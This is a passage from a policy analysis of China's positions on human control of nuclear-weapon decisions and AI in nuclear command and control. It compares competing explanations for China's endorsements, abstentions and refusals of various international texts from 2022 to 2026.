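In paragraph 33 of the 2026 report, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts the sentence after two joint statements with Russia and attributes it to "the heads of state of China and the United States".

In paragraph 33, China reports that two leaders affirmed a need, while its other nuclear promises are worded as commitments that hold whatever other states do. It "remains committed" to no-first-use in paragraph 7, and in paragraph 10 it "undertakes" not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

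The ministry also does not ask other countries to join, although it does for no-first-use. It could have invited France, Russia and the United Kingdom to affirm the same thing by adding a single clause.

All this fits a government that regards the sentence as part of its dealings with Washington, but there is a more mundane explanation. The five nuclear-weapon states use common headings for these reports, and paragraph 33 falls under transparency and confidence-building, where a state would naturally list what it has agreed with others. The official who drafted it may have just copied an agreed sentence into the obvious place. The preceding paragraph lists the targeting pledges, which began with two states and grew to include five, so the ministry does not assume that a commitment that starts as bilateral must stay that way.

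The report attributes the sentence to the "heads of state" and does not name Biden or Xi in connection with it. By April 2026, Trump had been in office for fifteen months and had not himself affirmed it with Xi. By choosing this wording, the ministry treated the sentence as a commitment between two countries that outlasts the leaders who made it. That is useful for China to have in writing, and the ministry wrote it three weeks before Trump arrived in Beijing.

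### Three meetings with Trump in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, which gave them three chances to repeat the sentence. Neither government has reported that they did.

| Meeting | On AI | On nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14–15 May | Agreed to new talks on AI safety | Trump says he proposed "denuclearization"; no nuclear arms control in Wang Yi's account |
| Washington, 23–25 September | AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Iran should not acquire them |
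| Shenzhen, 19 November | Xi says AI must remain under human control | With Putin, a dialogue on nuclear risks |

On the flight home from Beijing, Trump told reporters that he had raised denuclearisation with Xi and received "a very positive response", but added that he did not want to say anybody had committed. Foreign minister Wang Yi left nuclear arms control out of his statement on the visit. Wang stressed a new label for the relationship, "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and two days later the White House used nearly the same words. Davenport notes that the label is as much about politics and economics as about the military balance.

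The label matters to China. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), which lists the results of Xi's state visit to Washington in September, puts it first and adds that the relationship should rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". One would expect a government that cares about being treated as an equal to want these terms, and Washington agreed to them.

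The seventh item on the list sets up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. After the eight items, the list adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Any of these provisions could have mentioned human control of nuclear weapons, but none does, and neither does the American fact sheet as reported in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) describes the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

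The two governments gave their new dialogue different names. China called it an "AI Dialogue", and the White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. In Lima, officials had matched the two governments' statements on nuclear weapons almost word for word. The September texts suggest that officials worked together less closely this time, or that Trump's preference overrode them.

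It is also unclear whether the new dialogue is the right place to discuss nuclear command. Chinese and American teams discussed AI in September during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for both AI and nuclear weapons. If the Treasury leads for the United States, the Chinese officials who know most about the Biden–Xi sentence may have no natural counterpart on the American team.

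Xi came closest to the old language in Shenzhen, where he told Trump that their countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). China has used that phrase about AI in general since 2023, and Xi again did not connect it with nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the two leaders also agreed on minimum guardrails for AI safety, but the Chinese account includes no such agreement.

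On the same day, Xi, Trump and Putin issued their declaration on avoiding nuclear war. Xi spoke about human control over AI and, separately, about nuclear risk, but nobody connected the two. Reuters reported that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, so it is difficult to argue that a sentence on human control would have been too demanding.

This is a problem for the view, because if China's main condition for affirming human control were a meeting of leaders on equal terms, that condition was met three times in seven months, twice in China. The Americans may not have asked. Trump's interest in nuclear talks has been in reducing weapons, and it would be odd for him to seek a statement that Biden had already obtained. Xi may also have seen no gain in repeating what he had already said. Either explanation would be consistent with the view,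 but it would also mean that the 2024 statement depended on Biden wanting it, and that China's preference for bilateral deals explains less than it first appears to. A fourth chance could come in December, when Trump is due to host the Group of 20 summit in Miami, which Xi intends to attend.

### The Brookings and Tsinghua proposals

Experts from the two countries have gone further than their governments. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026).

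Jiang proposed that the two governments rule out letting AI decide independently to use nuclear weapons, which is similar in scope to the sentence from Lima. He added a second red line, against AI attacking nuclear command systems on its own initiative, and asked for protection of energy, finance and healthcare networks. Sisson similarly proposed that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications or its strategically important infrastructure.

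The rule on attacks closes a gap in both the broad and the narrow wording. Suppose an American AI system, built to probe Chinese networks, exceeds its instructions and disables part of China's early-warning system. A human in China would still decide whether to launch, but would have only minutes to judge whether the United States had disabled the system as the first step of an attack. China could keep its own pledge of human control and still face this danger, because another country's AI system caused it.

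For such a case, Jiang's proposals include a military hotline for AI incidents, so that one side could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. Freeman's work gives reason to doubt that the hotline would help. Chinese officials did not take American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, and faster technology does not make cautious officials more willing to answer.

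He also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. They could use the sentence from Lima in this way.

The proposals support the bilateral view better than prestige does. A hotline links two governments, and a promise not to attack another country's command system matters most between countries that might do it, so Washington and Beijing could reasonably want to settle these matters between themselves before bringing in sixty other governments. According to AsiaOne, the dialogue's work helps to inform official discussions, but neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. Of the main ideas, only a channel for AI incidents appeared among the results in September, and American officials had announced plans for one before the presidents met. It is not yet clear whether that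 channel will serve the two militaries, as Jiang wanted.

### Why hold back a promise that costs nothing?

An obvious objection is that if China wanted credit for acting responsibly, it could have endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul in September 2024 and also affirmed the sentence on human control with Biden in November. Neither text was binding, and China would have received credit twice for the same policy.

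Supporters of this view reply that China could not trade a concession it had already given to everyone. American officials had publicly asked China for a statement on human control, so they valued one. If China had endorsed the Blueprint, Washington would already have had the broad wording, and Biden would have had little reason to value the narrow one, let alone offer anything in return. Because China declined in Seoul, it could still offer the Americans a statement they wanted.

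China does sometimes treat nuclear diplomacy this way. When it ended the risk reduction talks in July 2024, it was withholding something Washington wanted in response to Washington's actions. Trump has also been quite open about bargaining with China. In May 2026 he said he was holding back a Taiwan arms package worth between 12 and 14 billion dollars, that the decision "depends on China", and that the package was "a very good negotiating chip".

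But the same episode counts against the idea that China would agree to the sentence itself only in exchange for a concession. China had broken off nuclear talks over US arms sales to Taiwan, and four months later Xi affirmed human control although the United States had not agreed to stop the sales. China must have wanted either very little in return or nothing. One can answer that China wanted recognition, and that Biden provided it by standing next to Xi. That may be true, but it is nearly impossible to disprove, since any meeting between the two presidents confers some status on both.

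China also makes larger promises without bargaining for them. It offers no-first-use to the whole world and unconditional assurances to every state without nuclear weapons, and asks nothing of those states in return. Both promises restrict what China may do with its arsenal far more than a statement on human control would. A defender of the bargaining argument would say that withholding a promise only makes sense if another state would offer something for it, and Washington has never shown much interest in doing so for Chinese no-first-use. This is a fair answer, though it means that China withholds promises that would restrict it less than the ones it gives freely.

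The argument is also weaker after November 2024. Once Xi had affirmed the narrow wording and China had published it, China could no longer offer it to Washington as a concession, so repeating the wording in any forum would have given nothing away. China still left human control out of its proposals for the 2026 NPT document. It also abstained on Mexico's resolution, which the United States opposed and which neither the United States nor its allies had drafted.

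Mexico's text did ask for more than Xi had given, which lends the argument some support. China has never accepted the broad wording from anyone, so its agreement would still be valuable to Washington. If China is holding back that agreement to use with Washington, it would probably seek something in exchange for it in the new AI dialogue, perhaps looser controls on chips. Nothing published so far indicates that either side has raised the broad wording there.

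## The view that China is keeping its military options open

China may also have declined the broad wording for military reasons. It may want AI in the systems that inform or carry out nuclear decisions, or want its rivals to be unsure whether it does. The sentence Xi affirmed with Biden would not rule out either, because it covers only the decision itself.

### Who holds the view

Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is the main person named as holding this view. After the Seoul summit, he told the South China Morning Post that China was taking part in talks but was "extremely cautious" about specific promises that "might tie its hands", according to APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry ‘Impedes’ Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. Zhao, who is a member of APLN, an Asia-Pacific network of security experts, added that China might fear pressure to reveal more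 about its nuclear weapons and command system. But he found it hard to tell whether limits on AI in nuclear systems were China's main concern, because the Blueprint for Action also contained many general commitments on military AI that China was not ready to make.

Other publications were less careful. GZERO's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported that, according to the White House, China had refused to commit to leaving nuclear decisions to humans. But Tarun Chhabra, the official it quoted in support, said only that autonomous systems should not get near a launch decision and that all countries should commit to this. The Pacific Research Institute's *In the Age of AI, Will Machines Start a Nuke War?* went further, inferring from China's "refusal to even discuss a ban" that China would use AI to launch nuclear weapons.

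Writers often run together three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Main support | Narrow wording | Broad wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| China plans automated launch | Inference from texts it declined | Rules it out | Rules it out |
| China wants AI in warning and decision support | Chinese technical papers and the move towards launch on warning | Does not cover it | Allows it if people stay involved and in control |
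| China avoids commitments about a force it keeps secret | Its record on other nuclear measures | Raises few questions about the command system | Raises many |

### A force that fears a first strike

The military argument starts from China's fear of losing its nuclear forces before it can use them. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, draws on Chinese-language sources to argue that this fear is the main reason the arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620. The United States has weapons that could destroy much of a small force on the ground, and missile defences that might stop some of the surviving missiles. Chinese leaders concluded that they could no longer rely on the old force to retaliate.

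Since 2020 China has built about 320 silos for long-range missiles in three desert fields. Silos cannot move, and any country with good satellites knows where they are. China can force an attacker to use more warheads by building many silos and leaving some empty, but a loaded missile is safest if China can launch it before the incoming warhead lands, which requires fast and reliable warning.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes Chinese efforts to achieve an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which the department considers similar to launch on warning. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the alert. If the missile takes half an hour to arrive, China has about 26 minutes left to check the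 warning, reach its leaders, let them decide and launch its own missiles from their silos.

The officials also report that China has probably loaded more than 100 of the silos and that in December 2024 it launched several long-range missiles in quick succession from a training centre. They expect China to keep refining and practising the capability for the rest of the decade.

These assessments come from China's main rival, and most are qualified with "probably" or "likely". According to The Edge Singapore, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian did not address the details when reporters asked about the loaded silos, but accused the United States of creating a "pretext" for upgrading its own forces.

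China confirms a small part of the American account. In its 2026 report to NPT members, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists early warning, command and control, and rapid response among the capabilities China is improving. The ministry does not mention AI or launch on warning there, and a 2015 Chinese white paper had already prioritized the same three capabilities, so the list reveals little about AI. The ministry also writes that China will strike back if it "suffers a nuclear attack", but does not specify whether an attack begins when enemy missiles take off or when they explode.

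### AI in warning and decision support

The argument for using AI is that leaders would have little time to respond to a warning. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, argued in June 2025 that a move towards launch on warning gives China more reason to use AI on warning data. Some Chinese experts expect AI to separate real alarms from false ones, which would give leaders longer to think, and to suggest possible responses. Others point out that there are few nuclear examples to train a model on, and that an enemy could show or hide things to mislead it.

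Some evidence suggests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is working on this. Richter and Tom, in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, cite several studies by PLA-affiliated authors on recognising ballistic missiles by merging data from different sensors. Some of the studies use AI-assisted models, and one came from people associated with the PLA's missile test complex at Korla, in Xinjiang.

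Richter and Tom worry that merging the data could weaken dual phenomenology, the US military's rule that two different information sources must confirm an incoming missile before the country retaliates. If an infrared satellite detects ten hot plumes and the radar detects nothing definite, the attack is unconfirmed under the rule. A model that merges the two feeds might still return a single result of "probable attack", and the officer reading it might not know that the radar had contributed almost nothing.

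They also find signs that the PLA puts speed first. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI found that their authors, unlike American military analysts, were mainly trying to avoid false negatives, such as missing a real attack. More recently, a research director in the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, was praised for removing security measures that slowed command.

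Journal articles show what researchers are interested in, not what China has installed, and Richter and Tom concede that they cannot tell with high confidence whether China has a two-source rule. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, gives somewhat more direct evidence about equipment, using technical, media and industry reports to list radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese systems that appear to use AI. Kania (2020), in *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, examined early indications that the PLA might use AI for warning, decision support and targeting. China therefore probably wants AI in these roles, but it is much less clear how directly the output would reach decision-makers.

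### What endorsing the broad wording would change

The narrow wording does not restrict any of this, since a leader who acts on a merged verdict has still made the decision. The broad wording would cover the software because it informs the decision, so people would have to stay involved in its critical steps.

The broad wording could also cover the systems that carry an order to the forces. Cunningham (2020) describes an automated command network that lets China's top leaders skip levels in the chain of command. Other governments could then ask who, if anyone, handles an order between Beijing and the launch crew.

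One American official's account gives this explanation some support. Pranay Vaddi, who was responsible for arms control at Biden's National Security Council, said on ChinaTalk's 2026 podcast *Nukes and AI* that Washington had worked for a couple of years to get China to make a statement similar to the American one. He called the result "much simpler" and "less expansive". The Americans evidently wanted something like the broad wording and got the narrow one. Vaddi did not explain why. China may have refused the rest, or the Americans may have preferred a short sentence to none.

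But the broad wording does not forbid AI in support roles, and the United States is pursuing such uses. On the same podcast, Chris McGuire, a former White House official who suggested the original American pledge, said it is "profoundly wrong" to read the principle as "no AI in NC3". He argued that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex", especially in early warning, but that the president should keep the decision to use the weapons. Congress has encouraged using machine learning to support decisions, including by merging sensor and intelligence data. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) predicts that AI will play a larger part in supporting nuclear decisions.

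Keeping a human "in the loop" has always allowed for the use of machines. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, it has meant in practice that a person checks and analyses what the command systems report, deals with technical problems and makes the launch decision. Britain's pledge of human political control also allows AI in support roles. There is less public evidence about France's plans, though France affirmed the same broad wording.

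China could therefore have endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul and gone on building an AI-assisted warning system, as the United States is doing. A defender of the view might answer that the broad wording would be harder for China to meet. While the United States can cite its two-source rule as evidence that people control the assessment, China would have less evidence to cite if it relied on a single merged verdict. This answer is reasonable, but it rests on a guess about Chinese warning procedures.

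### No public evidence of automated launch

There is no public evidence that China plans to let a machine launch nuclear weapons without a human order. Richter and Tom, who are otherwise worried about China's safeguards, think an automated retaliation system is unlikely. The Pacific Research Institute's inference from China's refusals also has a logical problem, because automated launch would break even the narrow wording that Xi affirmed in Lima. If he was willing to make a false promise there, China had no reason to refuse to make one in Seoul.

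The idea is not absurd, though. McGuire believes that only Russia has an automated system and that it built one because it did not trust its people to carry out a launch order, particularly after a strike on the leadership. China might have similar worries. Its nuclear orders come from a single body, the Central Military Commission, which an enemy could try to destroy. Xi has also removed two Rocket Force commanders and many other officers in his anti-corruption campaign.

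China appears to have dealt with the danger by protecting the people who give the order. Saalman describes command posts in hardened underground sites, on road vehicles and in aircraft. Cunningham found that China's first priority was strict control by top leaders over the alerting and use of nuclear weapons, and that the survival of the command system came second. An automatic launcher would put survival ahead of the leaders' control.

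The foreign ministry similarly reports that Chinese nuclear forces stay at a moderate level of alert in normal times, and that only an order from the Commission raises it. In 2020 China also kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, according to Cunningham. That practice may be changing, because a missile that has to leave its silo within minutes needs its warhead already attached.

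The Communist Party's insistence on political control also makes automated launch less likely. The PLA answers to the Party, and political commissars share authority with commanders. Larry Wortzel, a specialist on the Chinese military quoted by The Washington Times (2025), expects this dual command structure to affect how the PLA adopts AI, but he also sees an aggressive push towards autonomous systems at lower levels.

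Xi's purges may have made him trust officers less, but they have given him little reason to trust the equipment. The U.S. Department of Defense links corruption to silo lids that did not work properly, and says that a senior general complained of false reports to the Commission. Knowing this, Xi would be taking a strange risk if he let the missile force fire by itself.

Chinese experts have publicly argued against automation. In 2021 the PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, published a warning against automated retaliation that cited the nuclear false alarms of 1980 and 1983. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, wrote in 2024 that higher readiness among the major powers would make false alarms more likely. In APLN's *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Tianjiao Jiang, who contributed to the Brookings proposals, has urged the American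 and Chinese leaders to reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons. None of these writers sets policy, but the PLA Daily would probably not have published an attack on a system that the leadership was about to build.

This evidence bears much less on AI in support roles. Some of the Chinese experts who want people to make nuclear decisions also hope that AI will improve early warning. Centralised command may even increase demand for such AI. Saalman cites a study which found that orders in a nuclear campaign would most likely bypass the joint command and go from the Commission to the launch units. The few leaders at the top would have little time, and might depend heavily on whatever software summarised the warning data. Such a command system fits the narrow wording well, but the broad wording less well.

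### Secrecy without a hidden plan

China may avoid commitments about its nuclear force because it keeps that force secret, whatever it intends to do with AI. Other countries can be cautious in the same way. Perry World House lists wanting to stay flexible while a technology is new as one of the general obstacles to agreements on emerging technologies.

China's record on other nuclear measures supports this explanation. According to the Department of Defense, China is unwilling to advance talks on nuclear risk reduction, with the sole exception of affirming human control. China has also avoided commitments unrelated to AI, so a secret AI programme is not needed to explain its refusal in Seoul.

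Missile tests are a good example. In September 2024, the same month as the Seoul summit, China fired a long-range missile into the Pacific for the first time since 1980. It notified the United States, France, Britain, Australia and New Zealand beforehand, but it has shown no interest in a regular notification system with Washington or in joining the Hague Code of Conduct, whose members announce their launches in advance. China may likewise keep people at the critical steps in using nuclear weapons without promising to do so. However, it does have a launch notification agreement with Russia, so it will promise to give notice to a partner it trusts.

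Uncertainty may also have military value. If American planners do not know whether China would launch on warning, they have to consider that their warheads might hit empty silos. In its 2026 report, China's foreign ministry warns that "inappropriate transparency may also undermine strategic stability". This is a sensible concern for a smaller nuclear power, but it applies more to warning times and launch procedures than to AI. An automatic launch system cannot deter an enemy that does not know about it, and an enemy that merely suspects one exists may become more nervous in a crisis. Wortzel sees a related danger, that adversaries could misread which Chinese systems humans control.

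In a paper published in February 2026, Saalman regards China's position as ambiguous and open to change, partly because the white paper of November 2025 went back to human control of "relevant weapons systems" without mentioning nuclear ones. In April 2026, however, China repeated the Biden–Xi sentence to the NPT members, which it would hardly have done if it wanted them to doubt that a person would make the decision to use nuclear weapons. Any deliberate ambiguity must therefore be about the steps before and after that decision.

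Endorsing the Blueprint required no disclosure, so the secrecy argument depends on Zhao's point that pressure to disclose could come later. So far such pressure has not made the United States, Britain or France reveal the details of their command systems. Mexico's resolution challenged secrecy more directly, because it asked for published policies. China abstained, although a government worried above all about secrecy would have had good reason to vote no.

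## Which explanation fits the record

A fourth explanation is that China is acting like other large military powers, which routinely keep out of texts that might limit how they use a new technology. The table compares this "ordinary caution" with the three more specific explanations: that China puts no-first-use and UN-led rules ahead of other texts, that it prefers to deal with Washington, and that it is protecting its military options. Nobody has published forecasts of Chinese behaviour based on any of the four, so the table's predictions are inferred from the motives each one attributes to China. "Stay out" includes abstaining or voting no, and "either" means the explanation would fit whatever China did.

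| Text | No-first-use and UN rules | Washington first | Military options | Ordinary caution | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France–UK–US paper, 2022 | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out | Stayed out |
| REAIM, The Hague, February 2023 | Stay out | Stay out | Either | Stay out | Endorsed |
| US declaration, November 2023 | Stay out | Stay out | Either | Stay out | Stayed out |
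| REAIM, Seoul, September 2024 | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out | Stayed out |
| Biden–Xi sentence, November 2024 | Either | Support | Either | Either | Affirmed |
| Resolution 80/58 on military AI, 2025 | Support | Either | Either | Stay out | Probably voted yes |
| Resolution 80/23 on nuclear command, 2025 | Support | Support | Stay out | Stay out | Abstained |
| REAIM, A Coruña, February 2026 | Stay out | Either | Either | Stay out | Stayed out |
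| NPT draft, May 2026 | Either | Either | Resist | Resist | No objection reported |
| China–Russia–US declaration, November 2026 | Either | Include human control | Either | Either | Issued it without human control |
| Nuclear ban treaty declaration, December 2026 | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out | Stay out | Stayed away |

Seoul drew most of the press coverage, but it doesn't help choose between the explanations because all four predict that China would stay out. The same is true of the 2022 paper and the ban treaty conference. In the other rows, the explanation based on a preference for Washington gets three cases wrong. The ordinary caution explanation gets two wrong, as does the no-first-use and UN explanation. The military explanation gets none clearly wrong, but it allows either outcome in six of the eleven rows, so few rows could contradict it.

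A combination of explanations fits the record better than any single one. On texts about military AI in general, China's choice depends mostly on the forum. It supports texts at the UN and stays out of those elsewhere, except at The Hague. On texts about nuclear weapons, its choice depends on how much of the command chain the wording covers. These two rules account for seven of the eight texts they apply to, but it is easy to find two rules that fit eight cases after the event.

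### Who wrote the text, and where

The Netherlands and South Korea, both close American partners, hosted summits in the same series nineteen months apart. China endorsed the text from The Hague and declined the one from Seoul, so an American-aligned host is not enough to keep China from endorsing a text. Bad relations with Washington are not enough either, because China endorsed the Hague text in the same month as the dispute over its balloon, when its officials were not taking American calls.

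The comparison cannot show why China changed course, because the nuclear clause was only one of several differences between the two texts.

The A Coruña text and resolution 80/58 make a cleaner comparison. According to Reaching Critical Will, only the Netherlands and South Korea made general statements on the draft of 80/58 in the First Committee, at the stage when sponsors introduce their texts. These countries hosted the first two REAIM summits, so they were promoting much the same subject at the UN. China probably voted for the resolution in December 2025, but it declined the A Coruña text two months later. Neither text has a nuclear clause, and the United States supported neither. The most obvious difference is the forum, which fits China's stated preference for UN-led rules.

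China probably voted yes, but this is not certain. A yes vote among 167 is also less conspicuous than a name on a list of 35, and the resolution mainly arranged an exchange of views. Together, the two cases modestly support the UN explanation, and only for military AI in general.

China's abstention on Resolution 80/23 is harder to explain if China objects only to American-led texts, because the United States opposed this UN resolution. Defenders of that view can reply that Mexico asked for more than Xi had affirmed, and those who stress UN-led rules can point to the resolution's requests for transparency. But both replies rely on the resolution's content, so anyone who makes them accepts that a text's author and forum do not settle how China responds to it.

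A preference for bilateral deals would also be fairly new for China. *大国竞争中的军备控制与全球战略稳定*, a Chinese article on the lessons of US–Soviet arms control, notes that China has taken part in some multilateral arms control negotiations but never in bilateral ones like those between Washington and Moscow. The sentence agreed in Lima may be the start of a change, but a single sentence is weak evidence, especially since three meetings with Trump in 2026 did not produce another such sentence.

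### Has anyone offered China the narrow wording alone?

The 2022 paper, the Seoul text and resolution 80/23 all covered more than the decision to use nuclear weapons, and none of the known 2026 NPT drafts had a sentence on that decision alone. Since nobody has proposed wording limited to that decision by itself in a multilateral forum, China has never rejected it there.

The contrast between Seoul and Lima is much less informative than it looks, because between September and November 2024 the wording became narrower, but the other party, the rank of the people agreeing to it and the surrounding text also changed. China's agreement in Lima could be due to Biden's presence, which would fit the Washington explanation, or to the absence of the words "informing and executing", which would fit the military one. Pranay Vaddi's recollection that the Americans had sought something like their own,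 broader statement slightly favours the military explanation.

India offers a comparison because it had no summit bargain with the United States to protect. Its delegate told the First Committee on 3 November 2025 that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", then explained why India had abstained on Mexico's draft. The delegate said that AI in nuclear command was a complex subject, that some of the concepts lacked a common understanding, that AI might improve command systems, and that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology (UN Transcripts). India accepted roughly what Xi had accepted but did not support Mexico's draft, which went further.

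The parallel with India makes it more likely that scope was a real obstacle for China too. It does not prove this, because India also complained about balance and definitions and might not have been satisfied with a version limited to the decision.

A General Assembly resolution or a five-power statement with only the narrow sentence would be a much better test. China could accept it without limiting AI in early warning or planning, so under the military explanation it would have little reason to refuse. If China is saving its agreement for Washington, it would be likely to stall or ask for something in return. An outright refusal would be strong evidence against the claim that China objects only to the broader wording.

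### China beside the other nuclear-armed states

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for resolution 80/23, so an abstention by one of them reveals very little about that state in particular. The states' reasons for their votes are more informative, and Mennesson and Harjani have collected several.

| State | Own position on human control | Vote on 80/23 | Reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|
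| China | Narrow wording, affirmed with the United States | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-weapon states |
| India | Humans would take decisions on use | Abstained | Needs more discussion; AI may bring benefits |
| Pakistan | Supports the principle | Abstained | Omits risks outside NC3; ignores differences between states |
| Russia | Human judgment is "decisive" | No | Premature; nuclear-armed states should discuss it first |
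| United States, United Kingdom, France | Broad wording | No | Text did not reflect AI's potential benefits for NC3 |

Mennesson and Harjani write that China's reasoning resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon states, but they quote no Chinese statement, and those states did not all give the same reason. China may have agreed with Russia, with the three Western governments, or with both.

Pakistan's reasoning is closer to what China says elsewhere. Pakistan objected that the drafters had overlooked how much nuclear-armed states differ in how they manage their command systems and what they disclose about them. According to UN Transcripts, China made a similar complaint about Japan's resolution.

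Interest in military AI does not set China apart either. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from India's Observer Research Foundation, reproduces a comparison by Alice Saltini of the European Leadership Network, in which American, Chinese and Russian authors all discuss AI for early warning, command decisions and targeting. Kimball quotes the commander of US nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to his command's mission. If all three countries want these uses, that cannot by itself explain why the United States adopted the broad wording and China did not.

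India's votes are another reason to treat an abstention as poor evidence of a hidden programme. India voted the same way as China on the draft and on the two contested paragraphs, yet the same ORF analysis finds little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the short to medium term, and describes its defence AI industry as nascent. A defender of the military explanation could answer that countries also abstain to protect options they have not yet used. ORF itself advises New Delhi against "doctrinal rigidity", which makes that answer plausible.

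China's two refusals at the summits also look fairly ordinary. About 40 per cent of the countries attending in Seoul did not endorse the outcome, and about 59 per cent did not in A Coruña. If the two choices were unrelated, a country picked at random would have had about a 24 per cent chance of declining both (0.40 × 0.59). The real figure is probably higher, because a government that has declined one such text is more likely to decline the next. However, most of the countries that declined have no nuclear weapons, and we may learn little about China's reasons from theirs.

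The United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, have been blunter than China about rules for military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted for a general resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one a year later, warning of "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 5* (Acheson, 2025) quotes the American delegation as telling the UN First Committee that it "rejects all attempts by international bodies" to assert such control. Russia told the committee that it had heard no convincing argument for limiting weapons that use AI. China has not taken either the American or the Russian position.

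States also avoid texts from the other side, whatever the subject. In 2025 China, Russia and Belarus made general statements on a First Committee draft about not being the first to place weapons in outer space. The United States, the United Kingdom, France and India asked for a vote, and 52 governments opposed the draft in committee. Like human control, no first placement is a simple promise that outsiders would struggle to verify. The positions were roughly the reverse of those in Seoul. China likes such a promise when its partners write it, which is also why Western governments are suspicious of it.

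Ordinary caution is therefore a good answer to anyone alarmed by China's refusals alone. It explains less well why China endorsed the Hague text and probably voted for 80/58, which Russia and the United States opposed. It also cannot explain why three of the five nuclear-weapon states wrote the broad wording. Its defenders can say that those three gave up nothing because they were already keeping people in these roles. That may be true, but the defenders then need to explain why China would give up more by making the same promise, which requires either the military explanation or the politics of sponsorship.

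### Why states put off rules for new technologies

Research on arms control suggests some reasons why caution might be ordinary. *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil, 2019) argues that secrecy is why states usually regulate weapons that somebody already has instead of agreeing on limits before anyone builds them. A state that is ahead hides its work so that others cannot copy it, but its rivals hide theirs too, so it cannot tell how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Early limits appeal only to an unusually far-sighted leading state that suspects its advantage will be brief.

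Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, two historical cases (weather weapons and launch systems on the deep seabed) and data on early agreements since 1850. Applied to nuclear command, the argument would explain why neither Washington nor Beijing is seeking a ban on AI in warning systems, since neither knows how far the other has progressed. It explains less about a pledge of human control, because such a pledge lets both keep building these systems.

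*Dual Use Deception* describes a related tension between detection and disclosure. States want an agreement that lets them catch cheating, but the access this requires may expose unrelated secrets. Software that serves both ordinary communications and nuclear warning would make this tension severe. Again, the argument is strongest for a binding treaty with inspections, and none of the texts China declined was such a treaty.

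Perry World House argues that analysts often overstate obstacles of this kind. Armed forces adopt AI slowly, so an agreement reached now would not become obsolete within months. Much of the technology is commercial, and governments could refer to testing standards that are already partly public without disclosing a classified programme. If so, China gains less by waiting than Canfil's argument implies.

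*Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu 2025) gives a more specifically Chinese reason. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that China learned arms control as the weaker party. In 1963 Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring China, which had not yet tested a weapon, into a partial test ban. When China signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, it had conducted 45 tests and the United States 1,050, so the treaty froze a large American lead. Chinese officials concluded that the superpowers finish their own weapons work and then write rules for everyone else. They came to prioritize building a force that could retaliate and keeping it secret over reassuring other countries.

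Officials with that history would probably be suspicious of a rule on AI in nuclear command written by the country with the strongest AI industry. The explanations are hard to separate because, in Wu's account, suspicion of American authorship, secrecy about the force and the demand for equal security all come from the same experience. According to a University of Technology Sydney analysis that draws on Wu's work (UTS, 2025), the November 2025 white paper is mainly about making the deterrence relationship with the United States more equal. A bilateral statement that gives China equal status would serve that aim, as would better early warning.

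But the test ban is an imperfect precedent because, unlike a test ban, a pledge of human control would not lock in any country's lead. Wu's history is most relevant to the pledge's broad wording, which could prompt questions about China's command system.

Wu also argues that public pressure backfires, citing the first Trump administration's failed attempt in 2020 to shame China into talks. Pressure did not prevent agreement on human control, however, since Xi affirmed the principle six months after Paul Dean's public call.

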